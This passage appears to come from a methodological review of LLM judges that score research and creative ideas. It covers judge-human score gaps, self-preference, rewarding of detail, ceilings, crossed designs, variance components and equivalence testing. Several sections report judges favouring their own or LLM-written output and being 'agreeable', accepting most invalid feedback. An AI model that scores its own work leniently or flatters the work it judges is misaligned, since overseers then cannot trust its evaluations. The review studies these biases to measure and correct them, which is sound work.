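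One of the automatic scorers was ChatGPT-4o itself, which received the same instructions as the human raters. The others, OCSAI and CLAUS, are language models trained on people's ratings of such answers. All three scored both groups' ideas higher than people did, and the gap was larger for ChatGPT-4o's ideas than for the students'. When ChatGPT-4o was the judge, the gap was 1.50 points for its own ideas and about 0.7 for the students'.

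The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea. If an answer explained how to fill a shoe with sand and add pebbles and a tiny rake, only "portable Zen garden" would remain. The table shows how much higher ChatGPT-4o's ideas scored than the students' before and after the cut. The students' averages are approximate, because the study reports them separately for a more creative and a less creative half.

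| Scorer | Lead of ChatGPT-4o's ideas, full answers | Lead, core ideas only |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained people | −0.05 | Not rated |
| OCSAI | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

ChatGPT-4o lowered its average score for its own ideas by 1.43 points when the details were removed. Removing details should not lower the scores if the judge favors the ideas simply because they are its own. Much of its apparent self-preference was therefore a preference for detail.

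Domanti and colleagues emphasise a comparison with the more creative half of the students. All three scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o above this group when scoring full answers but below it when scoring core ideas, although OCSAI's difference on core ideas was only 0.04 points and just missed statistical significance. The reversal looks more general in this comparison than in the table. However, each scorer's own ratings determined which students counted as more creative, so selection probably raised that group's average.

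People did not rate the core ideas, and might have given them lower scores too if they had. The original human scores could also show little difference between the groups, because 94% of them were 2s. The experiment shows that the automatic scorers rewarded detail, but not how much more they rewarded it than people would. Domanti and colleagues cite earlier work in which OCSAI still gave LLM ideas higher scores after a similar cut.

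In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded answers instead of cutting them to a phrase. They compared seven LLMs with 30 people on a similar task and scored the answers with OCSAI, CLAUS and two tools that measure how far apart words are in meaning. The original LLM answers scored much higher for originality than the human ones, with a median standardised difference (*d*) of 1.46. Making the LLM answers less wordy while keeping their core ideas reduced the difference to 0.80.

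The rewording removed about 45% of the LLMs' advantage, so these tools' scores depend heavily on wording. The remaining 0.80 could reflect a real difference in originality or stylistic traits that survived the rewording. The scores all came from automatic tools, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

Length matters less in some tasks, such as those studied by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. The judges there gave longer answers higher scores, but this pattern almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. People and judges apparently valued longer answers about equally, perhaps because the extra length contained useful information. Controlling for length also left the estimates of self-preference nearly unchanged.

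For research ideas, the most informative version of these experiments would have both people and the judge score every idea in two forms, as originally written and as a short summary in a standard format. If the score gap between LLM and human ideas shrinks only for the judge, the judge was rewarding presentation more than people were. Summaries can remove details that make an idea feasible, so people and the judge should score feasibility from a version that keeps them.

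### When the gaps look equal

The gaps for two sources may be similar only because the judge's scores have reached the top of the scale. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent LLMs for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. In 441 ratings, 115 people scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the stories. Neither the people nor the judge knew who had written each story.

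| Criterion | Gap for human stories | Gap for LLM stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +1.17 | +1.72 | +0.55 |
| Originality | +1.55 | +1.82 | +0.27 |
| Surprise | +1.57 | +1.83 | +0.26 |
| Overall creativity | +1.74 | +1.73 | −0.01 |

The judge scored both groups of stories higher than people did, unlike the judges in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues. On overall creativity, the gap was about 1.7 points for each group. This doesn't mean the judge adds the same amount to every story, because its scores were at or near the top of the scale. It gave every LLM story the maximum score of 5, and the human stories averaged 4.90, which left no room for it to show a larger preference for the LLM stories.

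The judge had more room to score LLM stories above human ones on novelty, where it gave the human stories an average of 4.20. The gap on novelty was 0.55 points larger for LLM stories, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9. A ceiling also makes a judge useless for comparing LLMs with one another. This judge gave the same creativity score to all 100 stories from five models.

Tutone and colleagues call the pattern self-preference, but "preference for LLM writing" fits better because the judge was not one of the writers. The two groups of stories were also written from different prompts. Most of the human raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in translation, so some may not have read the same text as the judge. An LLM had translated the human-written stories, and if it smoothed their style, the raters would have seen less difference between the two groups.

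Too few ratings can also make gaps look equal. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, participants used a GPT or Claude model to create images, messages and humorous acronyms. GPT-5 judged the results, and three people rated 54 submissions for each task. GPT-5's average score was higher than the human average by 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and by 0.15 points for work done with Claude models. The 0.18-point difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

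That result does not show that the judge treated the two families equally. A *p*-value of 0.07 implies a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.37 points, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with one twice as large as the study observed. Showing equal treatment would require an interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

Even the observed difference would matter to someone comparing the families. The judge scored GPT-assisted work 0.29 points higher than Claude-assisted work, while people scored it only 0.12 points higher. More than half of the judge's lead for GPT would come from the judge exceeding people's scores by more on GPT-assisted work than on Claude-assisted work. The study's main comparison is less vulnerable to this problem. It tested whether a flattering or unflattering description of a model changed the quality of people's work. Each kind of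 description appeared equally often with both families, so extra credit for GPT-assisted work would raise the average for every description by about the same amount.

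## How can a study show that the bias belongs to the judge?

Researchers need to have several LLM judges, each with several prompts, score ideas produced by several methods for several tasks, and have people rate the same ideas. If the gap between a judge's scores and the human scores stays about the same across prompts, methods and tasks, the bias belongs to the judge, provided the human reviewers weren't unusually strict.

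A study that varies one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on two factors together. In tests by Sternlicht and colleagues, rewording a novelty prompt changed GPT-5.4's accuracy much more on pairs that included an LLM idea than on pairs of human ideas. Testing the prompts only on human ideas would have missed most of the effect.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every judge uses every prompt to score every idea. Suppose researchers write 20 task briefs and collect seven ideas per brief from a new method, seven from a baseline and seven from human experts. Six judges using the same three prompts would produce 7,560 scores for these 420 ideas. Three human reviewers per idea would supply only 1,260 ratings, but these would probably cost far more.

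Each reviewer should rate ideas from every method, so that a strict reviewer lowers all the methods' scores alike, but no reviewer has to rate every idea. *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) is a large-scale example. It split 2,800 product ideas into 100 lists, each balanced between human and LLM ideas, and had about ten people rate each idea. It recruited 1,002 people online, which works for consumer products, but a study of research proposals would need experts and could collect far fewer ratings.

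Reviewers also shouldn't be able to guess the source from the style. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) used a prompt to rewrite all the ideas in a common style, then mixed human and LLM ideas in random order before five trained people rated them. But if an LLM rewords the human ideas, a judge that favours LLM wording will favour them too, and its gaps will look equal for human and LLM ideas. The judge should therefore also score the original versions.

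Studies in which judges score ideas in batches need another control, because an idea may look better beside weak ones. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), six LLMs and three trained people rated the same 1,103 ideas. The researchers changed the order and grouping of the ideas each time an LLM rated them.

Many studies have only part of this design. Vaugrante and Hagendorff crossed models, prompts and scales, and had human ratings of every sentence. But one model, Grok 4.1, wrote all the sentences, so they could not test whether the gap depends on the writer.

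### A model of the gap

A mixed model, which combines fixed effects with random ones, can separate the possible sources of the gap. Let *D* be the judge-human gap for idea *i* when judge *j* scores it with prompt *p*. Method *m* produced the idea in response to brief *t*. Then

$$D_{ijp}=\mu+J_j+P_p+M_m+T_t+(JP)_{jp}+(JM)_{jm}+(PM)_{pm}+(MT)_{mt}+I_i+e_{ijp}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average gap across the whole study |
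| *J* | How much more lenient this judge is than the other judges |
| *P* | How much this prompt raises or lowers every judge's scores |
| *M* | How much larger the gap is for this method, averaged over the judges |
| *T* | How much larger the gap is for this brief |
| *JP* | This judge's particular reaction to this prompt |
| *JM* | This judge's particular preference for or against this method |
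| *PM* | How much this prompt favours this method |
| *MT* | How much larger the method's gap is on this brief than its other gaps suggest |
| *I* | What all the judges' gaps for this idea have in common |
| *e* | Noise and any remaining interactions |

Evaluator-intrinsic bias appears in μ and *J*, so if it explains the gap, those terms are large and all the terms containing *M* are small. The judge-by-method term *g* in the simpler score equation is split here into *M*, a preference that all the judges share, and *JM*, a preference that belongs to a single judge. A three-way term for judge, prompt and method may also be worth adding, because Sternlicht and colleagues found that the same rewording affected some judges' treatment of LLM ideas much more than others'.

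The human scores affect several of these terms. A strict panel raises μ, and a panel that dislikes one method raises *M* for that method. Error in an idea's human score becomes part of *I*, because every judge's gap for that idea uses the same human score. In Han and Kim's comparison of chat systems, three judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of the pairs of answers where each judge picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. A shared bias could explain the difference, but so could eccentric human votes, because each pair had only one. Collecting several human ratings per idea reduces this problem.

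Researchers can also model the individual ratings instead of the gaps, which lets them estimate each rater's leniency. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) did this for people's ratings of product ideas. People rated human ideas 40.6% novel on average and GPT-4's ideas 36.7%. The statistical model gave each rater a random intercept, for general leniency, and a random slope, for how differently they rated human and AI ideas. If LLM judges rated the same ideas, researchers could add a term for whether a rater is a person or an LLM. The interaction between that term and the idea's source would show whether LLM judges and people differ in how much they favour one source over the other.

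### Variance components

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, summarises such a model by its variance components, which are the amounts that each source, such as judges or prompts, contributes to the variance of the scores. The theory calls each source a facet. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if its levels are a sample from a larger set that the researchers want to draw conclusions about, and fixed if they care only about the levels they tested. The three generation methods in the example are fixed. The judges are fixed if the question is whether these six are lenient, but random if the question is whether LLM judges in general are lenient.

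Sunkavalli's audit of 12 LLM judges provides a full set of components for the Brazilian essays.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences in judges' general severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated scores from the same judge | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
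| Judges' different severity on particular topics | 1.0% |

The analysis has no component for generation method because students wrote all the essays. If an LLM had written half of them and some judges had favoured the LLM's essays, that preference would have been part of the 14.3% unless the analysis gave it a separate term.

Prompts can be a facet too. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting styles as a sample of those that researchers commonly use. It bases its conclusion about prompts on both their average effect and their interactions with the models. The interactions matter because a rewording that raises one judge's scores by a point and lowers another's by a point has no average effect across the two.

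Researchers can use the components to plan a study, because each one shrinks only with more of the right kind of data. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this to 350,000 scores that nine LLM judges gave to chat systems. With one judge, the variance of a system's score around its average over all such judges and questions is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system×question}}}{n}+\sigma^2_{\text{system×judge}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}{n}$$

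after leaving out anything that affects every system equally. More questions (*n*) shrink the outer terms but not the middle one, which is the judge's own preferences among systems. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference between two systems that one judge could reliably detect was 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. Those figures imply that a judge's extra credit to a system has a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 to 0.39 points.

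When the judges chose between pairs of answers, the system-by-judge variance almost disappeared. Pairwise judging may therefore help judges agree with one another, but Anand's model includes no human scores. If all nine judges overrated the same system, their shared error would appear in the model as a real difference in quality. Han and Kim also used pairwise judging, and some of their judges still ranked the systems very differently from people.

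*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* treats its human raters as interchangeable and randomly sampled. This assumption is harder to defend for LLM judges. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, Anand found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so six judges from two families are not like six independent draws.

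The variance components are also uncertain when a study uses few judges or prompts. With six judges and normally distributed leniency, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. With three prompts, the range is 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. A study with three prompts can show how much those prompts changed the scores, but it provides very little evidence about prompts in general.

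### Two patterns with different conclusions

Suppose human reviewers give average scores of 4.0 to a new method's ideas, 3.6 to a baseline's ideas and 3.8 to human experts' ideas. The table shows two sets of scores a judge might give.

| Ideas from | Humans | Judge, equal gaps | Judge, unequal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 4.0 | 5.3 (+1.3) | 5.8 (+1.8) |
| Baseline | 3.6 | 4.9 (+1.3) | 4.6 (+1.0) |
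| Human experts | 3.8 | 5.1 (+1.3) | 4.4 (+0.6) |
| New method's lead over baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

If the gap between the judge's scores and the reviewers' scores is the same for the new method's ideas as for the others, the judge scores all the ideas higher but gives the new method the same advantage as the reviewers do. This suggests that the judge is generally more lenient than the reviewers, but it doesn't show which of them is closer to the truth.

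With unequal gaps, the new method's lead over the baseline triples to 1.2 points, 0.8 of which come from the difference between the gaps. The experts' ideas also fall from second place to last. Subtracting the average gap of 1.13 from every score would not change the lead or the ranking. If a paper reported only the average gap, the two judges would look much alike.

A significance test on the judge's scores alone would make the problem worse, because it would treat the extra 0.8 points as a real advantage. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that such tests produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly. One likely reason is that a precise judge's scores have little noise, so even a small difference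 between its gaps becomes statistically significant.

Domanti and colleagues found a mix of the two patterns in their study of unusual uses for a shoe or a fork. The gaps below are for full answers rated on a five-point scale, and the students' figures are approximate.

| Automatic scorer | Gap for ChatGPT-4o's ideas | Gap for students' ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | +0.9 | +0.6 | 0.3 |
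| CLAUS | +1.3 | +1.0 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.7 | 0.8 |

Every gap is positive, which suggests that the scorers generally rate ideas at least 0.6 points higher than the human raters do. All three scorers added about 0.3 points more for ChatGPT-4o's ideas, and ChatGPT-4o added another 0.5 when scoring its own.

The general difference may come from the human raters, though, since they gave nearly every answer a 2. OCSAI and CLAUS learned from other people's ratings, so if they reproduce those ratings well, their higher scores suggest that the two human raters here were stricter than most. Converting CLAUS's scores from a scale of 0 to 1 may also have shifted them. A second human panel would help show whether the difference comes from the raters.

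### Showing that gaps are equal

When a test finds no significant difference in the gaps across methods, the data may be just as compatible with a large difference as with none. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge treats the methods alike, although researchers often conclude that it does.

Suppose the gap for individual ideas has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a study has 50 independent ideas per method. The standard error of the difference between two methods' average gaps is

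$$1.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}}=0.30$$

so the 90% interval extends about 0.5 points (1.645 × 0.30) on either side of the estimate. If the two average gaps came out exactly equal, the interval would still include a difference of 0.4, the whole of the new method's human-rated lead over the baseline. If the gaps truly differed by half a point, the usual test would miss it about 60% of the time.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists, then checks whether the data rule it out. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero, but researchers can choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out anything that large. In studies of back pain, for example, they might choose 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point.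 For an LLM judge, the limit should depend on how the scores will be used. If they will decide between methods about half a point apart, a difference in gaps of 0.3 might be acceptable, but one of 0.6 could change which method wins.

The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests. With a limit of 0.3, researchers use one test to try to rule out differences of −0.3 or below, and another to try to rule out differences of +0.3 or above. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can treat the gaps as practically equal. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

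Sunkavalli used this procedure to test whether a model update left a judge's agreement with people unchanged, allowing a change in weighted kappa of up to 0.02. For the update from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the 90% interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030. The interval included zero, so there was no clear evidence of a change, but it extended beyond 0.02, so the test did not show that the two versions were equivalent.

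Equivalence takes many more ideas than most studies have. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* gives precise methods, but an approximation is close enough here. For an 80% chance of showing that two gaps are within 0.3 points when they are truly equal, the number of ideas per method is

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times1.5^2\times8.57}{0.3^2}\approx430$$

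where σ is the standard deviation of individual gaps and Δ is the limit. Below about 136 ideas per method, the interval is always too wide to fit inside the limits, so the test cannot succeed. If the gaps truly differ by a harmless 0.1 points, the study needs about 700 ideas per method. Showing that all three methods in the example have equal gaps would take more still, because every pair of methods has to pass.

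Matching ideas by topic can lower these numbers. If a judge is generous about ideas on protein folding, and both methods supply ideas on it, the generosity cancels when researchers compare the methods within that topic. When the gaps for matched ideas correlate at ρ, the required number falls to about 430(1 − ρ), or 300 if ρ is 0.3. The reduction depends on how much the gaps vary by topic. Judges' severity hardly varied by topic in Sunkavalli's essay data, so matching would have helped little there.

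Adding reviewers also helps, but it can use their time inefficiently. Suppose each idea has two reviewers and their errors account for half of the variance in the gaps. Switching to four reviewers per idea would reduce the number of ideas needed per method from 430 to about 320, but raise the number of ratings from 860 to 1,280. When ratings are the main cost, having more ideas with fewer reviewers each is usually better.

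All these numbers apply to one judge with one prompt. A conclusion about LLM judges in general must also account for how their preferences differ. Suppose the extra credit a method receives varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which is within the range implied by Anand's results. The difference between two methods then has a standard error of at least 0.42 with one judge and 0.17 with six, however many ideas they score. Showing that the methods are equal to within 0.3 points, with 80% power, would take about 17 judges even with unlimited ideas. Most studies should therefore limit their claims to the judges they tested.

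### From results to conclusions

The next table lists the conclusions that different patterns support, assuming that the intervals are narrow enough to tell them apart.

| Pattern of gaps | Most likely explanation | Useful further check |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's gap is similar for every prompt, method and brief, while other judges' gaps are near zero | That judge is lenient | Test the judge on new briefs |
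| Judges from several families have similar gaps throughout, and a second human panel agrees with the first | LLM judges are lenient as a class | Carry out some of the ideas |
| Judges from several families have similar gaps throughout, but a second panel scores as high as they do | The first panel was strict | Add a third panel |
| A judge's gap is large with one reasonable prompt and near zero with others | The gap comes from the judge and prompt together | Try prompts that other researchers wrote |
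| Every judge's gap is larger for one method | The judges overrate that method, or the panel underrates it | Add a second panel, and have people and judges score plain summaries |
| Only one judge's gap is larger for one method | That judge favours the method, perhaps through self-preference | Test other models from its family |

A study can find more than one of these patterns, as the table of gaps from Domanti and colleagues shows. If the intervals are too wide, the results are inconclusive.

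The hardest part is telling whether the LLM judges are lenient or the human panel is strict, and adding more LLM judges doesn't help. Han and Kim tested whether judges from different companies could confirm one another's conclusions about which of two chat systems was better. On the 23 pairs where people had a clear preference, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched that preference 22 times. Both made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so comparing them with each other didn't reveal it.

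Another pattern in the same study fits the second-last row of the table. All the judges, which came from three companies, rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the human voters did. Pairwise judging removes general leniency, so this must be a difference in preferences. The judges may have undervalued those systems, or the voters may have liked something about them that careful experts would not reward.

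### Compression and ceilings

A judge that compresses the scale, like Judge B in the five-idea example, can seem to favour a weaker method even when it has no preference between methods. But compression makes the gap fall steadily as quality rises, so it cannot explain the unequal gaps in the three-method example. The method that people scored highest had the largest gap there, and the experts' ideas, which people scored in the middle, had the smallest.

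When compression is possible, researchers can add each idea's human score to the statistical model, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, or compare ideas that people scored equally. Noisy human scores weaken both solutions. Suppose one method's ideas have an average true quality of 5 and another's 3, and half of the variance in human scores within each method is error. Among ideas that people scored at 4, those from the better method were more often scored too low, and their true quality averages 4.5. Those from the weaker method were more often scored too high, and their true quality averages 3.5. An unbiased judge would score the first group one point higher on average and appear to favour the better method.

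A second set of reviewers fixes most of this. Researchers can match ideas on one reviewer's score and measure the judge's gap from another reviewer's score. In the example, the second reviewer would also average 4.5 and 3.5, so an unbiased judge would have a gap of zero for both groups. A compressed judge would still have different gaps for the two groups, because the matched ideas differ in quality by a point. It is better to choose methods or briefs so that the groups overlap widely in quality from the start.

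A ceiling on the scale can hide a difference between gaps, as it may have done in the story ratings that Tutone and colleagues collected. It can also create one. Suppose the scale ends at 7 and a judge adds two points to every score. Ideas that people score at 4 get a 6, but ideas they score at 6 can only get a 7, so the gap shrinks from two points to one.

Some judges give scores so near the maximum that an equivalence test could succeed just because there was no room for a difference. When Zhu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to score chat answers out of 10, for example, three of the five models averaged between 9.6 and 9.9. Researchers should report the share of each method's ideas that received the top score. If that share is large, they can have the judge choose between two ideas, one from each method, that people rated equally. A judge with no preference should pick each method about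 half the time.

### Judges that helped to produce the ideas

Many idea-generating systems use an LLM judge to discard weak ideas, which inflates that judge's scores for the ideas that remain. In the example with unequal gaps, the new method's gap was 0.8 points larger than the baseline's. If the method always kept the idea the judge scored highest out of five equally good ones, and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, selection would account for the whole difference.

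To test whether a judge's bias comes from selection or from a general preference for the method's ideas, researchers can save a random sample of those ideas before any selection. They can then have people, the judge that made the selection, and a judge that played no part in it rate both the random and the selected ideas. If the gap between the selecting judge's scores and people's ratings is larger than the other judge's gap only for the selected ideas, errors during selection are the likely cause. If it is also larger for the random ideas, the selecting judge favours the method's output in general.

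If developers tuned the method's prompts on the judge's scores, the judge may prefer the method's ideas because of that tuning, so the study also needs ideas from an untuned version of the method.

### Human ratings for only one method

A study might save money by collecting human ratings only for the baseline and using them to correct the judge's scores for every method. In the example with unequal gaps, the baseline's gap is 1.0. Subtracting it from every score gives the new method 4.8 and the baseline 3.6. This corrects the baseline's score but leaves the new method's lead at 1.2 points instead of 0.4, and the study could not detect the error from its own data.

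With pass-or-fail verdicts, this kind of correction can make a wrong comparison worse. Suppose 50% of method A's ideas and 40% of method B's are truly feasible. The judge accepts 90% of feasible ideas from either method, but it accepts 30% of A's infeasible ideas and 50% of B's, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The judge therefore accepts 60% of A's ideas and 66% of B's, so B scores higher even though more of A's ideas are feasible. Testing more ideas would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct the error. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the general point that a judge with equal accuracy on both versions of a product only changes the size of the difference between them, but unequal accuracy can reverse it.

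Now suppose researchers check the judge against people on A's ideas only. They find acceptance rates of 90% for feasible ideas and 30% for infeasible ones, and apply the standard correction to both methods:

$$\text{corrected share}=\frac{\text{share accepted}-0.3}{0.9-0.3}$$

This gives the correct 50% for A but 60% for B. The correction increases B's false lead from 6 percentage points to 10 because it also divides the judge's errors by 0.6. The worse the judge is at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones, the smaller this divisor and the larger the error.

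*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal like this in real data. Two LLM judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For one judge, the divisor was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. For the other, it was 0.18 on Gemma's and 0.53 on Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. In simulations, a shared correction could also be less accurate than no correction.

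Fiedler recommends checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model before applying the same correction to all of them. This check requires human labels for every model, so sharing a correction saves much less labelling than expected. With a limited budget, a study of research ideas would do better to have people rate a random sample of ideas from each method than every idea from one method.

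## What causes the high scores, and can they be corrected?

Nobody has established why LLM judges often score research ideas higher than people do. Researchers have proposed several causes: training that rewards agreeable answers, a judgment inside the model that its score doesn't reflect, standards that differ from people's, and a lack of expert taste. The experiments for each cause usually leave room for another explanation. Correcting a judge's average score is easier than explaining why it's high, and requires only a random sample of ideas that people have also scored. But that correction doesn't make the judge better at telling good ideas from bad ones.

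### Training towards agreeable answers

Developers usually train a chatbot partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to like encouragement. A judge built on such a model might therefore be less likely to call an idea unoriginal. If so, a model trained on critical text should give lower scores.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared novelty comments from 19 LLMs with reviewers' comments on 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology. Each model read a paper's own description of what was new and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments. GPT-4o's share of positive comments was close to the reviewers', but it wrote fewer negative comments and more neutral ones. SEA-S, a model tuned on peer reviews, wrote substantially more negative comments than the reviewers and fewer positive ones. Wu and colleagues infer that general-purpose models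 tend to write what pleases their users, while tuning on reviews makes models critical, sometimes so critical that they invent faults.

The result fits that explanation but doesn't test it directly. SEA-S and GPT-4o are built on different base models, so the difference between them may not come from tuning on peer reviews. A cleaner test would compare SEA-S with its base model. The reviewers had also read whole papers, while the models were given only the authors' claims about their own work, which seldom mention weaknesses. That alone could explain why GPT-4o found less to criticise.

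Tuning on reviews didn't bring the balance of comments much closer to the reviewers' either. To match the reviewers' mix of positive, neutral and negative comments, about 30% of GPT-4o's comments on a typical paper would have to change category, compared with 28% for SEA-S. With the same prompt, the other seven models tuned on peer reviews all matched the reviewers' mix less closely than GPT-4o did, and some had trouble following the instructions.

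*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that LLM judges too rarely reject things. In the study, 14 LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and experts labelled the feedback from six of them. Most of the judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

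A judge like this can look nearly unbiased if most of what it reads is good. Suppose it accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. If a share *g* of the items is valid, the share it accepts is

$$0.96\,g+0.75\,(1-g)$$

About 92.5% of the feedback in the study was valid, so this judge would accept 94.4%, only two percentage points too many. If half the items were invalid, it would accept 85.5%, which is 35 points too many. The same judge could therefore seem accurate on polished work and very lenient on rough research ideas. It would also understate the differences between methods, because a 10-point difference in the share of valid items would change the share it accepts by only 2.1 points.

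Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness", but that describes the judges' errors without explaining them. Every judge missed the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback, which suggests that some of the mistakes were just hard to find. Asking the judges whether the feedback is wrong could separate the two explanations. An agreeable judge should then say yes too often, while a judge that can't find the mistakes should still miss them.

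General agreeableness also fits poorly with cases where LLM judges are stricter than people. Sunkavalli's judges scored almost all essays lower than people did, and GPT-5.4 rated conference papers lower than the human reviewers did. If agreeableness raises scores for research ideas, something about the task or the prompt must bring it out.

### Using known results to correct the judges

Jain and colleagues also tried to correct the judges' errors without labelling feedback from every new model. They knew how often each model, acting as judge, had accepted feedback from each of the other models. They assumed that each judge accepts a fixed share of valid feedback and a fixed share of invalid feedback, whoever wrote it, and estimated those shares jointly with the accuracy of all 14 feedback writers. They used human labels for some of the writers to constrain the estimates.

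Without any human labels, estimates of a writer's accuracy were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five writers, the estimate for the sixth was off by an average of 1.2 points. The best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, was off by at most 2.8 points.

These figures may overstate how well the regression works. Each of its six tests had only one writer left to test, so its "maximum" error is the average of six single errors, while the voting rule's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The writers were also similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4% accurate. Guessing each writer's accuracy as the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression improved on that, but by less than the drop from 15.8 to 1.2 suggests.

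The method also assumes that judges treat every writer alike. For research ideas, it would have to assume there is no judge-by-method interaction, but studies often need to test whether there is one.

### A judgment that the model doesn't express

LLMs often list the same objections to an idea as expert reviewers, but still give it a middling score. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, suggest that the model's judgment is more accurate than the score it gives. They tested this on the five-category benchmark from *Is this Idea Novel?*, starting with six proprietary models, including some newer ones.

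The newer models did no better than the older ones. Their average F1 scores across the five categories ranged from 15.1 to 17.1, below the 18.5 or so that random scores would get. But they weren't all lenient. GPT-5.4's main problem was compression, meaning that it gave too many ideas the same score. Its F1 for category 3 was 48.3, close to the 47.8 it would have had by giving every idea a 3, so it probably gave most of them a 3. The reviewers' average was 3.2, so the average gap between its scores and theirs would be near zero.

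To find the unexpressed judgment, Schopf and colleagues looked inside open-weight models. As a model processes text, it represents what it has read so far as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. The method has three steps:

1. The model reasons about an idea's novelty, using descriptions of the categories without their numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a simple classifier (a logistic regression) predicts the category from the last hidden state. The classifier has learned from ideas with known human scores.
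3. The predicted category goes into the model's text, and the model writes a justification for it.

Averaged over nine models, the method's F1 was 22.30% higher than that of the best competing approach, a relative improvement equivalent to a rise from roughly 18 to 22. The best model reached only 25.2, so the results are still poor. The method did spread the scores out more, and most models correctly identified at least one idea in the lowest category, but the three Qwen3 models still identified none.

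It is less clear that the classifier detects a judgment the model has already made, because it learns from human scores and could pick up any feature of an idea that correlates with novelty, such as its topic. Schopf and colleagues also applied classifiers at earlier points in the text. The average F1 was 20.0 at the first word of the reasoning, before the model had worked through the idea, 18.9 halfway through, and 22.3 at the end. Reasoning may add some information about novelty, but much of what the classifier uses seems to be present before the model reasons. Training the same classifier on a plain numerical summary of each idea's text would show how much the judge itself contributes.

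In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the judges' hidden states. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that should not affect the score, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open-weight judges, each kind of cue shifted the hidden states in a characteristic direction.

The researchers then added that shift to the hidden states for answers without the cue, and the judge scored those answers as if they had it. Subtracting the shift from the hidden states for answers with the cue brought their scores close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that this shift affects the score and isn't just a by-product of reading the cue.

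But these cues mostly lowered the scores. Across seven judges, unfavourable cues took off 0.36 to 0.94 points on a ten-point scale, while favourable ones added at most 0.24 on average. The directions also differed by type of cue, and substituting one cue's direction for another's had less than half the effect. So the study didn't find a single "leniency direction" that researchers could remove from a judge of research ideas. Researchers could look for one by comparing a judge's hidden states for ideas it overrates with those for ideas it scores as people do, then checking whether subtracting the difference corrects its scores for new ideas.

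### Different standards

A judge may also score an idea differently from people because it gives weight to different qualities. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* tested this in three studies. The 1,103 ideas mentioned earlier came from the second.

In the first study, six LLMs rated how important 26 features are to a product's creativity, on a scale from 1 to 7. Novelty features averaged 6.07 and usefulness features 4.13. Feasibility, one of the usefulness features, got 3.35. The LLMs on average treated 17 of the features as important, whereas earlier research had found that people treat all 26 that way.

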